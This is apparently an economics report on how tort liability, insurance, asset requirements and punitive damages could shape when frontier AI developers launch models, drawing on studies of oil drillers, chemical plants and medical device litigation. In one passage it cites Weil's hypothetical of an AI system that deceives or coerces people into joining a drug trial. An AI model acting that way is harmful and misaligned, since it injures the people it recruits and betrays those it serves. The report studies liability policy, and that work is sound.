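Shavell's model treats care as effort, which doesn't use up the firm's assets. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that if care costs money, a firm at risk of bankruptcy may take either too much care or too little. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) explains why: a dollar the firm spends on care is a dollar that victims can't collect if the accident happens anyway, so if the probability of an accident is p, that dollar effectively costs the firm only 1 − p dollars.

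Suppose a firm has $10 million and a 50% chance of causing $10 million of harm. A $1 million precaution would cut that chance to 41%. This would prevent only $900,000 of expected harm, so the precaution would cost society more than it saves. The firm would still buy it. Without the precaution, the firm expects to lose $5 million. With it, the firm spends $1 million and has a 41% chance of losing its remaining $9 million, for an expected loss of $4.69 million.

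Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this effect is small for rare catastrophes. With a 1% risk, the discount on care is one cent per dollar. In the trillion-dollar example, a developer would need to have about $198 billion at stake, instead of $200 billion, before testing is worth the money.

In *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) find that potentially insolvent firms may favour measures that make an accident less likely, but don't overspend on measures that only make it smaller. A developer with $50 billion gains nothing by cutting a possible loss from $1 trillion to $100 billion, because either would bankrupt it. It might therefore test a model before launch but neglect staged access, emergency shutdown plans and other ways to keep an accident small.

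### What a developer's owners can lose

A developer may have far more to lose than its cash. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion from its stock market listing and a private placement, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI most recently targeted a private valuation of $1.25 trillion. In the trillion-dollar example, a developer that could lose only $119.5 billion would launch at once, while one that could lose $1.5 trillion would test for the full 6.4 months.

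A firm's valuation is closer than its cash to what the owners have at stake, because victims can claim against the whole business in a bankruptcy. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) describes the bankruptcy of the asbestos company Johns-Manville, in which most of the firm's value went into a $1.7 billion trust for victims. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

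The deterrent that liability adds may be smaller than an AI developer's high valuation, because much of that value consists of profits that investors expect in the future. A catastrophe might wipe out those profits, through lost customers or a government ban, before any court ruled. The owners would therefore have a strong reason to test even without tort law, and the company would have little left to pay damages.

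Victims may also settle for less than the company is worth. In an example from Hansmann and Kraakman, a company worth $3 billion causes $10 billion of harm, and the victims accept $2.5 billion to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Debt reduces the owners' stake further, because lenders with a claim on specific assets get paid before accident victims.

A high valuation can also make delay more expensive. If a month's delay reduced the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 0.2%, it would cost the owners $3 billion, more than the $2.5 billion a month that testing initially saves. The developer would launch immediately, even though it could pay for all the harm from the accident.

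### Laboratories inside large companies

Some frontier developers belong to larger companies. Google, for example, has a large advertising business that could help pay for harm caused by its AI models, so it has reason to take more of that harm into account than a start-up with a similar model would.

A large company can protect its other businesses by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary, because a parent company normally loses only what it invested as a shareholder. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous waste companies have used subsidiaries in this way. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors transport its crude oil. An AI company could train its riskiest models in a subsidiary with little money, or take a minority stake in an independent laboratory and buy access to its models.

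Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a parent company and its subsidiary and make the parent pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Shavell notes that making parents or lenders liable reduces risk to the extent that they have their own assets at stake and can control what the firm does.

### Minimum assets

A law could bar firms from a dangerous activity unless they have enough assets. In the model in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), the best requirement is always lower than the harm a firm could cause. Firms whose assets almost cover the harm already behave nearly as they should, so excluding them would prevent little harm and stop some worthwhile activity.

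Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million would exclude some operators who would gladly pay the $100,000.

Such a requirement would change release dates mainly by forcing some developers out of the market. Developers that already met it would have no new reason to test. If the minimum in the trillion-dollar example were $100 billion, a developer with $150 billion could stay in business and would still launch without testing. The remaining developers might slow down with fewer rivals, but Shavell's model leaves out competition. Owners could also invest more to meet the requirement, which would give them more to lose.

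### Compulsory insurance

Insurance lets a firm cover a loss it could never pay itself by charging it a premium it can afford. Suppose the law required the developer with $50 billion to insure against the full $1 trillion. A fair premium would be $10 billion at a 1% risk, and 6.4 months of testing would lower it to $2 billion. Testing would save $8 billion in premiums and cost $3.2 billion in lost profit. The developer would therefore test for as long as one with $1 trillion of its own.

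The law has to make liability insurance compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If a firm with $30,000 in assets insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses that victims would otherwise bear.

Compulsory insurance can also exclude fewer worthwhile activities than an asset requirement. Shavell imagines an activity with a 10% chance of causing $100 of harm, from which some people gain $5 and others $15. Only those who gain $15 should take part. A $10 insurance premium deters those who gain $5 and lets anyone who can afford it take part. An asset requirement would have to be $50 to deter the same people, so it would also exclude people who gain $15 but have less than $50.

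These advantages depend on whether the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. If it can't, the premium stays the same however long the developer tests. If full cover had a fixed premium of $10 billion, the developer would launch at once or not at all. Compulsory insurance may then lead firms to take less care than they would without it, and Shavell concludes that requiring firms to hold minimum assets may work better. An insurer could easily check whether an AI developer had run a test, but it would struggle to judge whether the test was good enough to find the danger.

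Insurance cover is also limited. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil says that policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. With that much cover, the developer with $50 billion would have about $60 billion at stake, which is still far too little to make testing financially worthwhile in the trillion-dollar example.

### Making shareholders pay

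Hansmann and Kraakman would abolish limited liability for torts. If a company couldn't pay its victims in full, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their holdings. If a hotel fire caused $200 million more harm than the hotel company could pay, an investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million. In the trillion-dollar example, the shareholders of the developer with $50 billion would together owe $950 billion.

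Such a rule could affect a launch through the share price. At a 1% risk, the shareholders would expect to owe $9.5 billion, so investors would pay less for shares in a developer that planned to launch without testing. Hansmann and Kraakman prefer this rule to fixed insurance or asset requirements because regulators would struggle to set the right level for each firm as technology changed.

Stock markets have worked without limited liability. California made shareholders liable for their portion of company debts from 1849 to 1931, apparently without crippling the state's industry. But few accidents in that period were large enough to bankrupt a big company, so this history is weak evidence that shareholder liability makes firms more careful.

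Under the proposal, damages would be hard to collect after a catastrophe of this size. Shareholders can go bankrupt too, and foreign courts may refuse to enforce judgments against those who live abroad. Shareholders might also sell their shares to escape liability when they heard of an accident, so Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned shares when victims filed their claims or somewhat earlier.

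In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki objects that collecting from every shareholder would take thousands of lawsuits, and proposes making the people who control a company liable instead. That would be simpler, but a founder whose wealth was mostly shares in the developer might have little left to pay with.

### Punitive damages for near misses

None of these remedies helps with a disaster that leaves no court to award damages. Weil includes human extinction in this category, along with other disasters that would stop the legal system from functioning. The developer's leaders would still want to survive, but the prospect of damages would give them no further reason to be careful.

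In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an accident shows that the developer risked a much larger one that it could not pay for. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Unable to recruit enough patients honestly, the system deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them are harmed and sue. If launching the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would also owe punitive damages equal to a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy.

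Weil's formula for the punitive damages in a particular case is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm for which victims could never recover damages in court. CP is the harm to the plaintiff, and CT is the total recoverable harm that the developer should have expected. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of this measure across all recoverable injuries. The last fraction concentrates damages on the accidents for which such precautions would most reduce the catastrophic risk.

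Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm, N, is $10 billion. The same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller incident with $100 million of provable harm, so the expected provable harm, CT, is $10 million. If this is the only kind of recoverable harm, the last fraction is 1. When the incident happens, CP is $100 million, ten times CT, so the punitive award is $100 billion. Before launch, the developer has a 1 in 10 chance of having to pay that award, so its expected payment is $10 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

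The developer with $50 billion can't pay a $100 billion award, so it expects to lose $5 billion, half the intended amount. This is still 100 times the $50 million it would expect to lose if it were liable only for the catastrophe. If delay costs $500 million a month and testing reduces both risks at the earlier rate, the developer now tests for 3.7 months instead of launching immediately. If the smaller incident had only a 1 in 100 chance, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the developer would again launch immediately.

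The result also depends on how courts calculate CT. Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm the system actually caused. In the example, that estimate would reduce the award to $10 billion and the developer's expected payment to $1 billion, which would be too little to delay the launch.

Developers might also prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this danger and relies on the last part of the formula to limit it. Using expected harm also helps, because halving the chance of the smaller incident doubles the award. But the developer with $50 billion would lose $50 billion whether or not the award doubled, so it could halve its expected payment without making the model any less likely to cause a catastrophe. Writing for the Institute for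 Law & AI, Weil also acknowledges that liability works less well for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

American law would have to change before courts could apply the formula. Weil says in the AXRP interview that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to compensatory damages. In the example, they would be 1,000 times as large.

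Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests that experts could base estimates on tests of whether the model could cause one and whether it would. Weil argues that the estimates could be rough as long as juries didn't consistently err in one direction, because the developer's decision to launch depends on how much it expects to pay. Weil wants a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to wait, perhaps six months, for better safety tools.

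## Experiments and field studies of firms that cannot pay

In theory, a firm that can't pay for the harm it may cause takes too little care and enters activities it should avoid. Economists have tested this on students in laboratories and on oil and chemical companies. The studies measure pollution, spending on safety, departures from the market and the sale of risky assets. None measures when a company launched a product, but each of these outcomes has a rough counterpart in a developer's decision to release a model.

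### Care in the laboratory

Kornhauser and Schotter published an early experiment in 1990, in which subjects chose how much to spend on preventing accidents over 35 rounds. Under negligence, most consistently took the level of care the rule required. Under strict liability, they spent too much in the early rounds and too little in the later ones. But the accident losses were small compared with what the subjects owned, and there were no real victims, since only the person who caused an accident lost money.

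Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, changed both features. They paired each potential injurer, who had 40 tokens, with a potential victim, another student who could lose all their tokens. Each round had a 5% chance of an accident, which the injurer could cut to 1% by paying one token. The victim had 30 tokens in some sessions, which the injurer could always repay, and 50 in others, which the injurer could not fully repay. The table gives the average share of rounds in which injurers paid for the precaution.

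| Rule | Victim could lose 30 tokens | Victim could lose 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% |

Liability made subjects more careful, and strict liability and negligence worked about equally well. Whether the injurer could pay in full made no significant difference.

This doesn't show that insolvency is harmless, because the theory predicted no difference at these stakes. The precaution cost one token and reduced the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so it was worth buying for any strictly liable injurer with more than 25 tokens to lose, and the injurers always had at least 35. Those who couldn't pay in full stood to lose more than the others, since an accident took everything they had left instead of 30 tokens. Testing whether insolvency reduces precaution would have required giving some injurers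 only 10 or 20 tokens.

The experiment was also small. Each cell of the table is based on 30 people whose behaviour varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* (Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, 2022) reports an experiment in which two firms caused harm together and could spend money to reduce its size. Insolvency led subjects to spend too little on safety. This fits Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's prediction that firms at risk of insolvency will neglect measures that only limit the size of an accident.

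The stakes in such experiments are tiny. In Angelova and colleagues' experiment, the precaution cost about €0.17 and an accident could cost the injurer at most €6.67. Games like this can show whether people understand a liability rule and respond to it, but not how a board behaves when it might lose the company.

Subjects in these experiments also act on motives that may be weaker in a company. When they were not liable, subjects still paid to protect a stranger about half the time, though those who described themselves as selfish paid less often. *Laws and Norms* reports another experiment, which included rules enforced too weakly to deter a purely selfish person. Liability made subjects more considerate, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence.

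### Which drillers left Texas

The best field evidence on exit comes from the Texas oil and gas industry, where thousands of small firms operate a few wells each. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak into groundwater or the air. A firm with little money could instead go bankrupt and leave the state to plug it.

In June 2001, Texas passed a law that required every oil and gas operator to post a bond, a financial guarantee that helps pay for the cleanup if the firm doesn't. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then did much less environmental damage and produced less. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better records.

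Each firm had to meet the requirement when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when to comply, and Boomhower could compare firms that already had a bond with firms that didn't yet need one. The figures below, from Boomhower's online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, show the share of firms that left the industry in each 12-month period starting in March.

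| Firms by size | 2001 | 2002 (bonds required) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the exit rate across firms of all sizes by about 5 to 7 percentage points that year. A comparison with Louisiana gives 7.5 points, so a national shock such as a change in the oil price is unlikely to explain the increase.

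A typical firm in the smallest fifth earned less than $27,000 a year. Boomhower puts the expected damage from one abandoned well at roughly $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater, but warns that the estimate depends on strong assumptions. Even if the true figure were half that, one well could do more damage than such a firm earned in two years.

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Bonds cost more for firms that insurers considered risky, so the bond requirement was hardest on firms that were both poor and careless.

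New operators generally took over good wells. In the year the bonds were introduced, 12.8% of smaller firms' most productive leases were transferred, compared with 3.9% in neighbouring years. The transfer rate for all of those firms' leases rose from 9.0% to 15.6%. The smaller firms that stayed in business cut their output by about 5%.

### Pollution after the bonding law

Boomhower found that firms leaving the industry abandoned a total of about 16 unplugged wells a month before the change and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter across the industry and by a third among the smallest 80% of firms. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

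The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the rest. Half of the records lacked a permit number that would reliably link them to a firm, so Boomhower had to use statewide totals and couldn't tell whether the small firms caused the improvement.

These figures also combine two effects. Some firms became more careful, while some careless firms left and better ones took over their wells. The distinction matters a lot for predictions about AI developers, because an industry with a handful of leading firms can't improve much by losing its worst fifth.

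The bonds achieved this even though they paid for only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). The state's backlog of abandoned wells is still growing, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). So a requirement far below the potential harm can change firms' behaviour, but it leaves much of the problem unsolved.

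### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

Federal appeals courts long disagreed about how far limited liability protected a parent company from its subsidiary's cleanup costs under Superfund, the main American law on cleaning up toxic sites. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary that caused the pollution, or merely could have controlled it. Others held it liable only in cases of abuse, such as fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, so parents in about half the country suddenly faced less risk of liability.

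Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the regions where the law changed with plants in regions where it had always been narrow, using data on almost 7,000 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They controlled for differences between parents and between chemicals, so a general change in one company's policy or in the use of one chemical wouldn't explain the results.

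In the five years after the ruling, toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. At plants with publicly traded parents, the rise was about 17%. Ground pollution did not rise at plants with no parent company, and there was no increase in air or water pollution, which Superfund cleanups rarely dealt with. These two results make it more likely that the ruling caused the increase.

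Akey and Appel found that the plants became about 15% to 17% less likely to improve their production processes in ways that reduced waste, but found no clear change in output or employment. The ruling therefore increased pollution by reducing care much more than by increasing the amount of dangerous activity.

The effect also appeared where the theory predicts. Ground pollution rose at subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, but not at those with better credit. Among publicly traded parents, the estimated effect was about three times as large for those closer to financial distress. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives gained more from swings in the share price, which suggests that how a company pays its managers can matter as much as its wealth.

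Subsidiaries also became financially weaker. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Akey and Appel suggest that parents may have left less money in their subsidiaries once a subsidiary's insolvency cost the parent less, although the additional pollution could also have damaged the subsidiaries' finances. They found no statistically clear increase in closures.

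### Moving risky work to firms with less to lose

Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that the risk of very large liabilities leads companies to split off hazardous stages of production into separate firms. If so, stricter liability can make a large company look safer while the danger moves to a firm that can't pay.

Research on strict liability for toxic releases has found signs that it both deters accidents and leads firms to avoid liability. Akey and Appel cite a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin as evidence that strict liability is associated with fewer environmental accidents, while Angelova and colleagues cite the same study for how firms escape strict liability. Both effects can occur together, since strict liability can make solvent firms more careful while giving them a reason to pass some of their riskiest work to others.

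The most detailed recent evidence again comes from oil and gas wells. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed wells as they passed between companies. According to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary by the NBER, the research organisation that issued the paper, the data cover hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% change operators in a typical year. The least valuable wells change hands most often, and the buyer is usually smaller than the seller.

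Five years after a sale, a well that no longer produces is 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that stayed with its owner. A well that a large firm sold to a small one is about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than one that a large firm kept. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, so a firm that sells hundreds of old wells can avoid a large bill.

Some of these sales have a motive other than escaping liability. A small firm with low costs may be able to run an old well profitably after a large firm would have shut it, and wells sold to small firms are more likely to keep producing. The data can't separate the two motives for a particular sale. But once the Texas reform made small operators post bonds, production moved towards larger firms. Requiring buyers to show that they can pay therefore seems to affect who ends up with the dangerous assets.

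### Why the laboratory and field results differ

Angelova and colleagues found no effect of insolvency, while the field studies found substantial effects. The simplest explanation is that injurers in the experiment could always pay for at least 70% of the harm, while a small driller might be able to pay for almost none of it. The field results don't contradict the experiment, because it didn't include the conditions under which the theory predicts carelessness.

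Companies also have options that the students lacked. A student couldn't leave the game, sell the risk to a poorer student or move tokens into a separate account, and much of what happened in Texas came through exit and sales. The students could also picture their victim as another person in the room, whereas a parent company's managers may never meet the people living near its subsidiary's landfill.

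The field studies have their own weaknesses. Plants report their own emissions, and the Texas law may have coincided with other changes that particularly affected small firms. Still, the two main field studies found consistent results from opposite changes in the law. Pollution fell when Texas made it harder for firms to avoid paying and rose when the Supreme Court made it easier.

### From drilling and chemicals to AI companies

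A frontier developer resembles a small Texas driller only when it causes more harm than it can pay for. A company worth a trillion dollars can compensate one user injured by its chatbot, which puts it in the same position as the largest fifth of drillers, whose exit rate barely moved. It would be as judgment-proof as a one-well operator if its model caused several trillion dollars of damage. Both studies concern harms that firms cause regularly and can foresee, since every well eventually needs plugging, so they provide little evidence about how managers treat a disaster that has never happened and probably won't happen next year.

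Losing firms would also affect frontier AI differently from Texas drilling. Texas could lose a large share of its smallest operators with little effect because others took over their best wells. A bond that a frontier developer couldn't afford might remove one of only a few serious competitors. In Baumann and Heine's racing model, the remaining developers would then slow down, but the Texas data can't test that prediction because drillers don't race to be first with a new product.

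Akey and Appel's study is the closer parallel, at least for laboratories inside large companies. It covers wealthy corporations as well as poor ones, and its main finding concerns spending on safety. If AI companies behaved the same way, a parent company protected from its laboratory's debts would cut back on testing and safeguards. These cuts could bring a launch forward by weeks, or leave the date unchanged and make the model more dangerous. The chemical plants had to obey waste-disposal rules while operating, which limited how far they could cut back. American AI developers face fewer such rules, so their response could be larger than 5% to 9%.

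Large companies may also discount a catastrophe because they expect a government bailout, which Trout lists among the things that weaken a firm's incentive to take care. A government might well rescue an AI company on which banks, hospitals and the military depended, whereas nobody would have rescued a driller with one well.

Shifting the risk of a frontier model to a poorer firm looks hard. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars, and a developer that sold its best model to a company with almost no assets would give up the profits along with the liability. Large firms mostly sell the wells that are worth least to them. The nearest equivalent in AI would be licensing an older model, or a risky use of a current one, to a small business with few assets. The developer could then delay its own consumer product for fear of lawsuits while the same model reached the public on schedule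 through the small business.

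## Statistical studies of liability and new products

Studies of drillers and chemical plants show how liability affects care in existing businesses, but not how it affects when companies launch something new. Economists have looked for an effect on innovation in research budgets, patents and applications to sell new products. Many people in industry expect the effect to be harmful. In 1990 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that product liability in the United States was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation".

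Statistical studies have found mixed results. Greater liability was associated with more research at large manufacturers and more patents for medical devices. But makers of medical implants developed fewer products after lawsuits drove away their suppliers, and device makers launched fewer products while patients were suing them. The results differ partly because different parties were liable, and partly because in some cases lawsuits were already under way.

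### Insurance costs at large manufacturers

In an influential early study published in 1993, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared what large American manufacturers paid for product liability insurance in the mid-1980s with what those firms spent on research. Insurance costs are a rough measure of the lawsuits a firm expects, even if no one has sued it yet.

Liability can discourage research by making new products more expensive to sell, or encourage it by rewarding firms that find safer designs. Viscusi and Moore found that low and moderate liability costs increased product innovation, while very high costs reduced it. At the average level in their sample, liability costs raised the share of sales revenue that firms spent on research by 15%, for example from 4% to 4.6%.

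The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes. One would expect this if firms were responding to liability, because lawsuits over defective designs had become more prominent.

The study's main weakness is its cross-sectional design, which compares different firms at about the same time instead of following the same firms as their liability changes. A firm that sells complicated new machines may do a lot of research because its technology is advancing quickly, and pay high premiums because insurers find new machines hard to judge. Its research and premiums would then both be high even if neither caused the other. Researchers can adjust for some of the differences between a machine maker and a paper mill, but they can't measure all of them.

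Research spending is also a poor indicator of launch dates. A firm may spend more because it is testing a product for longer, which delays the launch, or because it is rushing to replace a dangerous product with a safer one.

### Damage caps and medical device patents

Studies that follow the same places through changes in the law avoid some of the problems of a cross-section. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) covers American states between 1985 and 2005, when 25 states introduced, removed or reinstated caps on non-economic damages, which compensate victims for harms such as pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo counted the medical device patents that inventors in each state applied for.

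When a cap was in force, inventors applied for about 14% fewer of these patents. For a state with 28 device patents a year, the median without a cap, that is about four fewer a year. Most of the decline came more than five years after the reform. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments didn't fall, so a general slump in invention probably doesn't explain the decline.

Galasso and Luo explain the result through doctors, who can face malpractice suits over the devices they use. In their model, a doctor values a treatment at

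b − r × H

where b is its benefit, r is the chance that it leads to a bad outcome and H is the cost to the doctor that follows from one. Even an insured doctor loses time and reputation in a dispute. A damage cap lowers H. The table applies the formula to three invented treatments.

| Treatment | Benefit | Chance of a bad outcome | Value if H is $10,000 | Value if H is $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
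| Standard treatment | $1,000 | 6% | $400 | $760 |
| New, safer device | $900 | 4% | $500 | $740 |
| New, riskier device | $1,100 | 8% | $300 | $780 |

The doctor adopts the safer device when H is high, although it helps patients slightly less than the standard treatment, and prefers the riskier device, which helps them more, when H is low. Liability therefore creates demand for some inventions and destroys it for others. Patents fell under damage caps, which suggests that liability had created more demand than it destroyed.

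Other results fit this explanation. Caps had a much larger effect in fields with frequent malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry and optics. They had no clear effect on the most or least valuable patents, with value measured by how often later patents cited them. Doctors would presumably use an excellent device and reject a useless one with or without a cap.

The effect may not have come entirely through doctors. Most of the reforms applied to torts in general, so they could also have reduced what device makers owed. Galasso and Luo discount this possibility because federal law displaced state claims against the makers of reviewed devices, but the Supreme Court didn't settle how far that protection went until 2008.

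The same mechanism could work for AI. A hospital or law firm that is liable for its mistakes has a reason to buy a model that makes fewer of them, which gives developers a reason to build one. But inventors often file patents years before anyone sells the product, and many patented ideas never reach the market. So the malpractice study shows that liability can encourage safer technology, but it does not show that liability leads to earlier launches.

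### When suppliers stopped selling implant materials

Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants in the 1990s. Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy in June 1990 after surgeons reported that its implants were breaking apart and damaging bone. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money.

According to Galasso and Luo (2019) in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, DuPont then faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from this business.

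Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont told its customers that it would phase out sales for permanent implants within about a year. In an industry survey, around 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show why a supplier might leave instead of raising its price. Suppose the most each customer would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and production costs are negligible. Without liability, the supplier earns most by charging $50, and half the customers buy. If each unit also brings $40 of expected liability, the best price is $70, and only 30% buy. Once expected liability exceeds $100 a unit, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves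 the market. If the supplier earns most of its money elsewhere, leaving hardly changes its other business.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits had started, to see whether the lawsuits also affected patenting of products such as artificial hips. Before 1990, the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, implant patents fell to 36% below the level they would have reached had they kept pace with patents for other devices. The gap grew as more suppliers withdrew, and by 1995 it was four times as large as in 1990.

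Applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also fell. Among the highest-risk devices, applications for implants fell by about half relative to comparable products, although this estimate is less precise. The decline therefore affected products close to sale as well as early inventions.

Two findings by Galasso and Luo suggest that the lack of materials was an important cause of the fall in patenting, and that implant makers' fear of being sued and weaker demand from patients do not fully explain it. Foreign implant makers also faced American product liability law when they sold in the United States, but they could buy materials more easily from suppliers abroad, and their patenting fell much less than that of American firms. Hospital records showed no clear fall in implant procedures.

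In August 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing, testing or making the implant and their material was not defective. Implant patenting caught up with patenting of other devices four or five years later. The law may not have been the only cause, because implant makers had also been looking for new suppliers and offering to cover suppliers' legal costs.

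Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year across four common types of implant. They describe the figure as illustrative because it doesn't fully count the benefit of fewer faulty devices.

### General-purpose inputs and AI

Polymers are general-purpose inputs that many industries use. Galasso and Luo argue that large suppliers of such inputs may abandon their riskiest markets, especially if harm is hard to predict and many of their customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. They name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen.

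A frontier AI model is also a general-purpose input. If a start-up builds a medical assistant on a developer's model and then fails, injured patients have the same reason to sue the developer that Vitek's patients had to sue DuPont. The developer could respond by forbidding medical uses of its model, which might keep the medical assistant from ever launching but would not delay the model. Similarly, DuPont's own polymer patents showed no clear fall after the lawsuits.

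But AI developers have less reason to leave than DuPont did. Medical implants brought polymer makers a tiny fraction of their revenue, while health care could be a large market for an AI company. DuPont also sold many of its materials through wholesalers, which made it hard to charge implant makers more than other customers. An AI developer that runs its model as an online service can charge more for risky uses and require proof of insurance. In Tsoy's model, a provider passes the cost of its liability on through fees, but the implant market suggests this works only if the provider can set a suitable fee for each use.

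A developer that publishes a model's weights is in a worse position than DuPont, because it can't charge more for risky uses or stop supplying the model for them.

### Product launches during lawsuits

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) comes closest to measuring launch timing. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and recorded when each one applied to the FDA to sell a new device. Most devices of moderate or high risk need an application before they go on sale, though the application date is not the launch date.

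Galasso and Luo then matched these applications with 37 mass litigations, in which federal courts had brought similar lawsuits from different states before a single judge. The litigations involved 16 of the firms and 215,483 individual cases. A typical litigation lasted about seven years.

In product categories that faced lawsuits at some point, a firm had a 37% chance of filing at least one application in a year without active litigation. During litigation, the chance fell to about 22%, a decline of roughly 40%. At these rates, the average gap between years with a new application would grow from under three years to more than four.

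The decline began in the first year of litigation and lasted until the litigation ended. Applications returned to their old level from about the second year afterward. The pattern was the same in short and long litigations, which suggests that firms were waiting for the lawsuits to finish rather than needing a certain number of years to develop a safer device.

Companies have a legal reason to delay redesigning a product while patients are suing over it, because the patients' lawyers may use the change to suggest that the old design was defective. The rules on such evidence vary between states, but lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation. Galasso and Luo heard the same concern from people in the industry. Unlike the extra testing in the economic models, waiting for a court doesn't itself make the product safer, and it could keep an improved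 version from patients.

Being sued seems to have been enough to slow firms down, even if they didn't lose in court. Defendants won about 21% of the lawsuits and lost only 8%, while most of the rest were settled or still pending. Applications fell slightly more at firms that lost, but the difference wasn't statistically clear.

### Did the lawsuits cause the slowdown?

Bad publicity about a dangerous product, or something similar, might both lead a firm to launch fewer devices and attract lawsuits. Galasso and Luo adjusted for injury reports and recalls, and the decline remained. They also allowed for separate trends in each firm's different areas of technology. The most detailed version of this adjustment reduced the estimated fall from about 15 percentage points to 10 and made it less certain. A fall of about a quarter, instead of 40%, is therefore a plausible lower estimate.

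The FDA publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions, which lawyers search for potential cases. Between 1999 and 2019, it also collected 5.8 million reports in a database that it didn't release. As another check, Galasso and Luo compared the two and found that public reports made litigation more likely, while additional hidden reports did not. They could therefore study differences in litigation that came from what lawyers could see, and more litigation of this kind was also associated with fewer applications.

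This method supports the direction of the effect but not its size. One version implies that litigation lowers the chance of an application by 109 percentage points, which is impossible. The 40% figure is more credible because it comes from directly comparing the same firms and product categories over time.

Judging by the hidden database, lawyers would probably find more cases to bring if the law required AI developers to publish reports of accidents involving their models. Developers would then have a reason to record fewer accidents, much as they may avoid tests whose results could be used against them.

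### Rivals and other product lines

Among the 45 device firms, the slowdown was limited to the affected product category, although litigation could slow a whole company by using up its money and its managers' time.

| Firm and product category | Change in the yearly chance of an application | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants, category under litigation | −15 percentage points | Yes |
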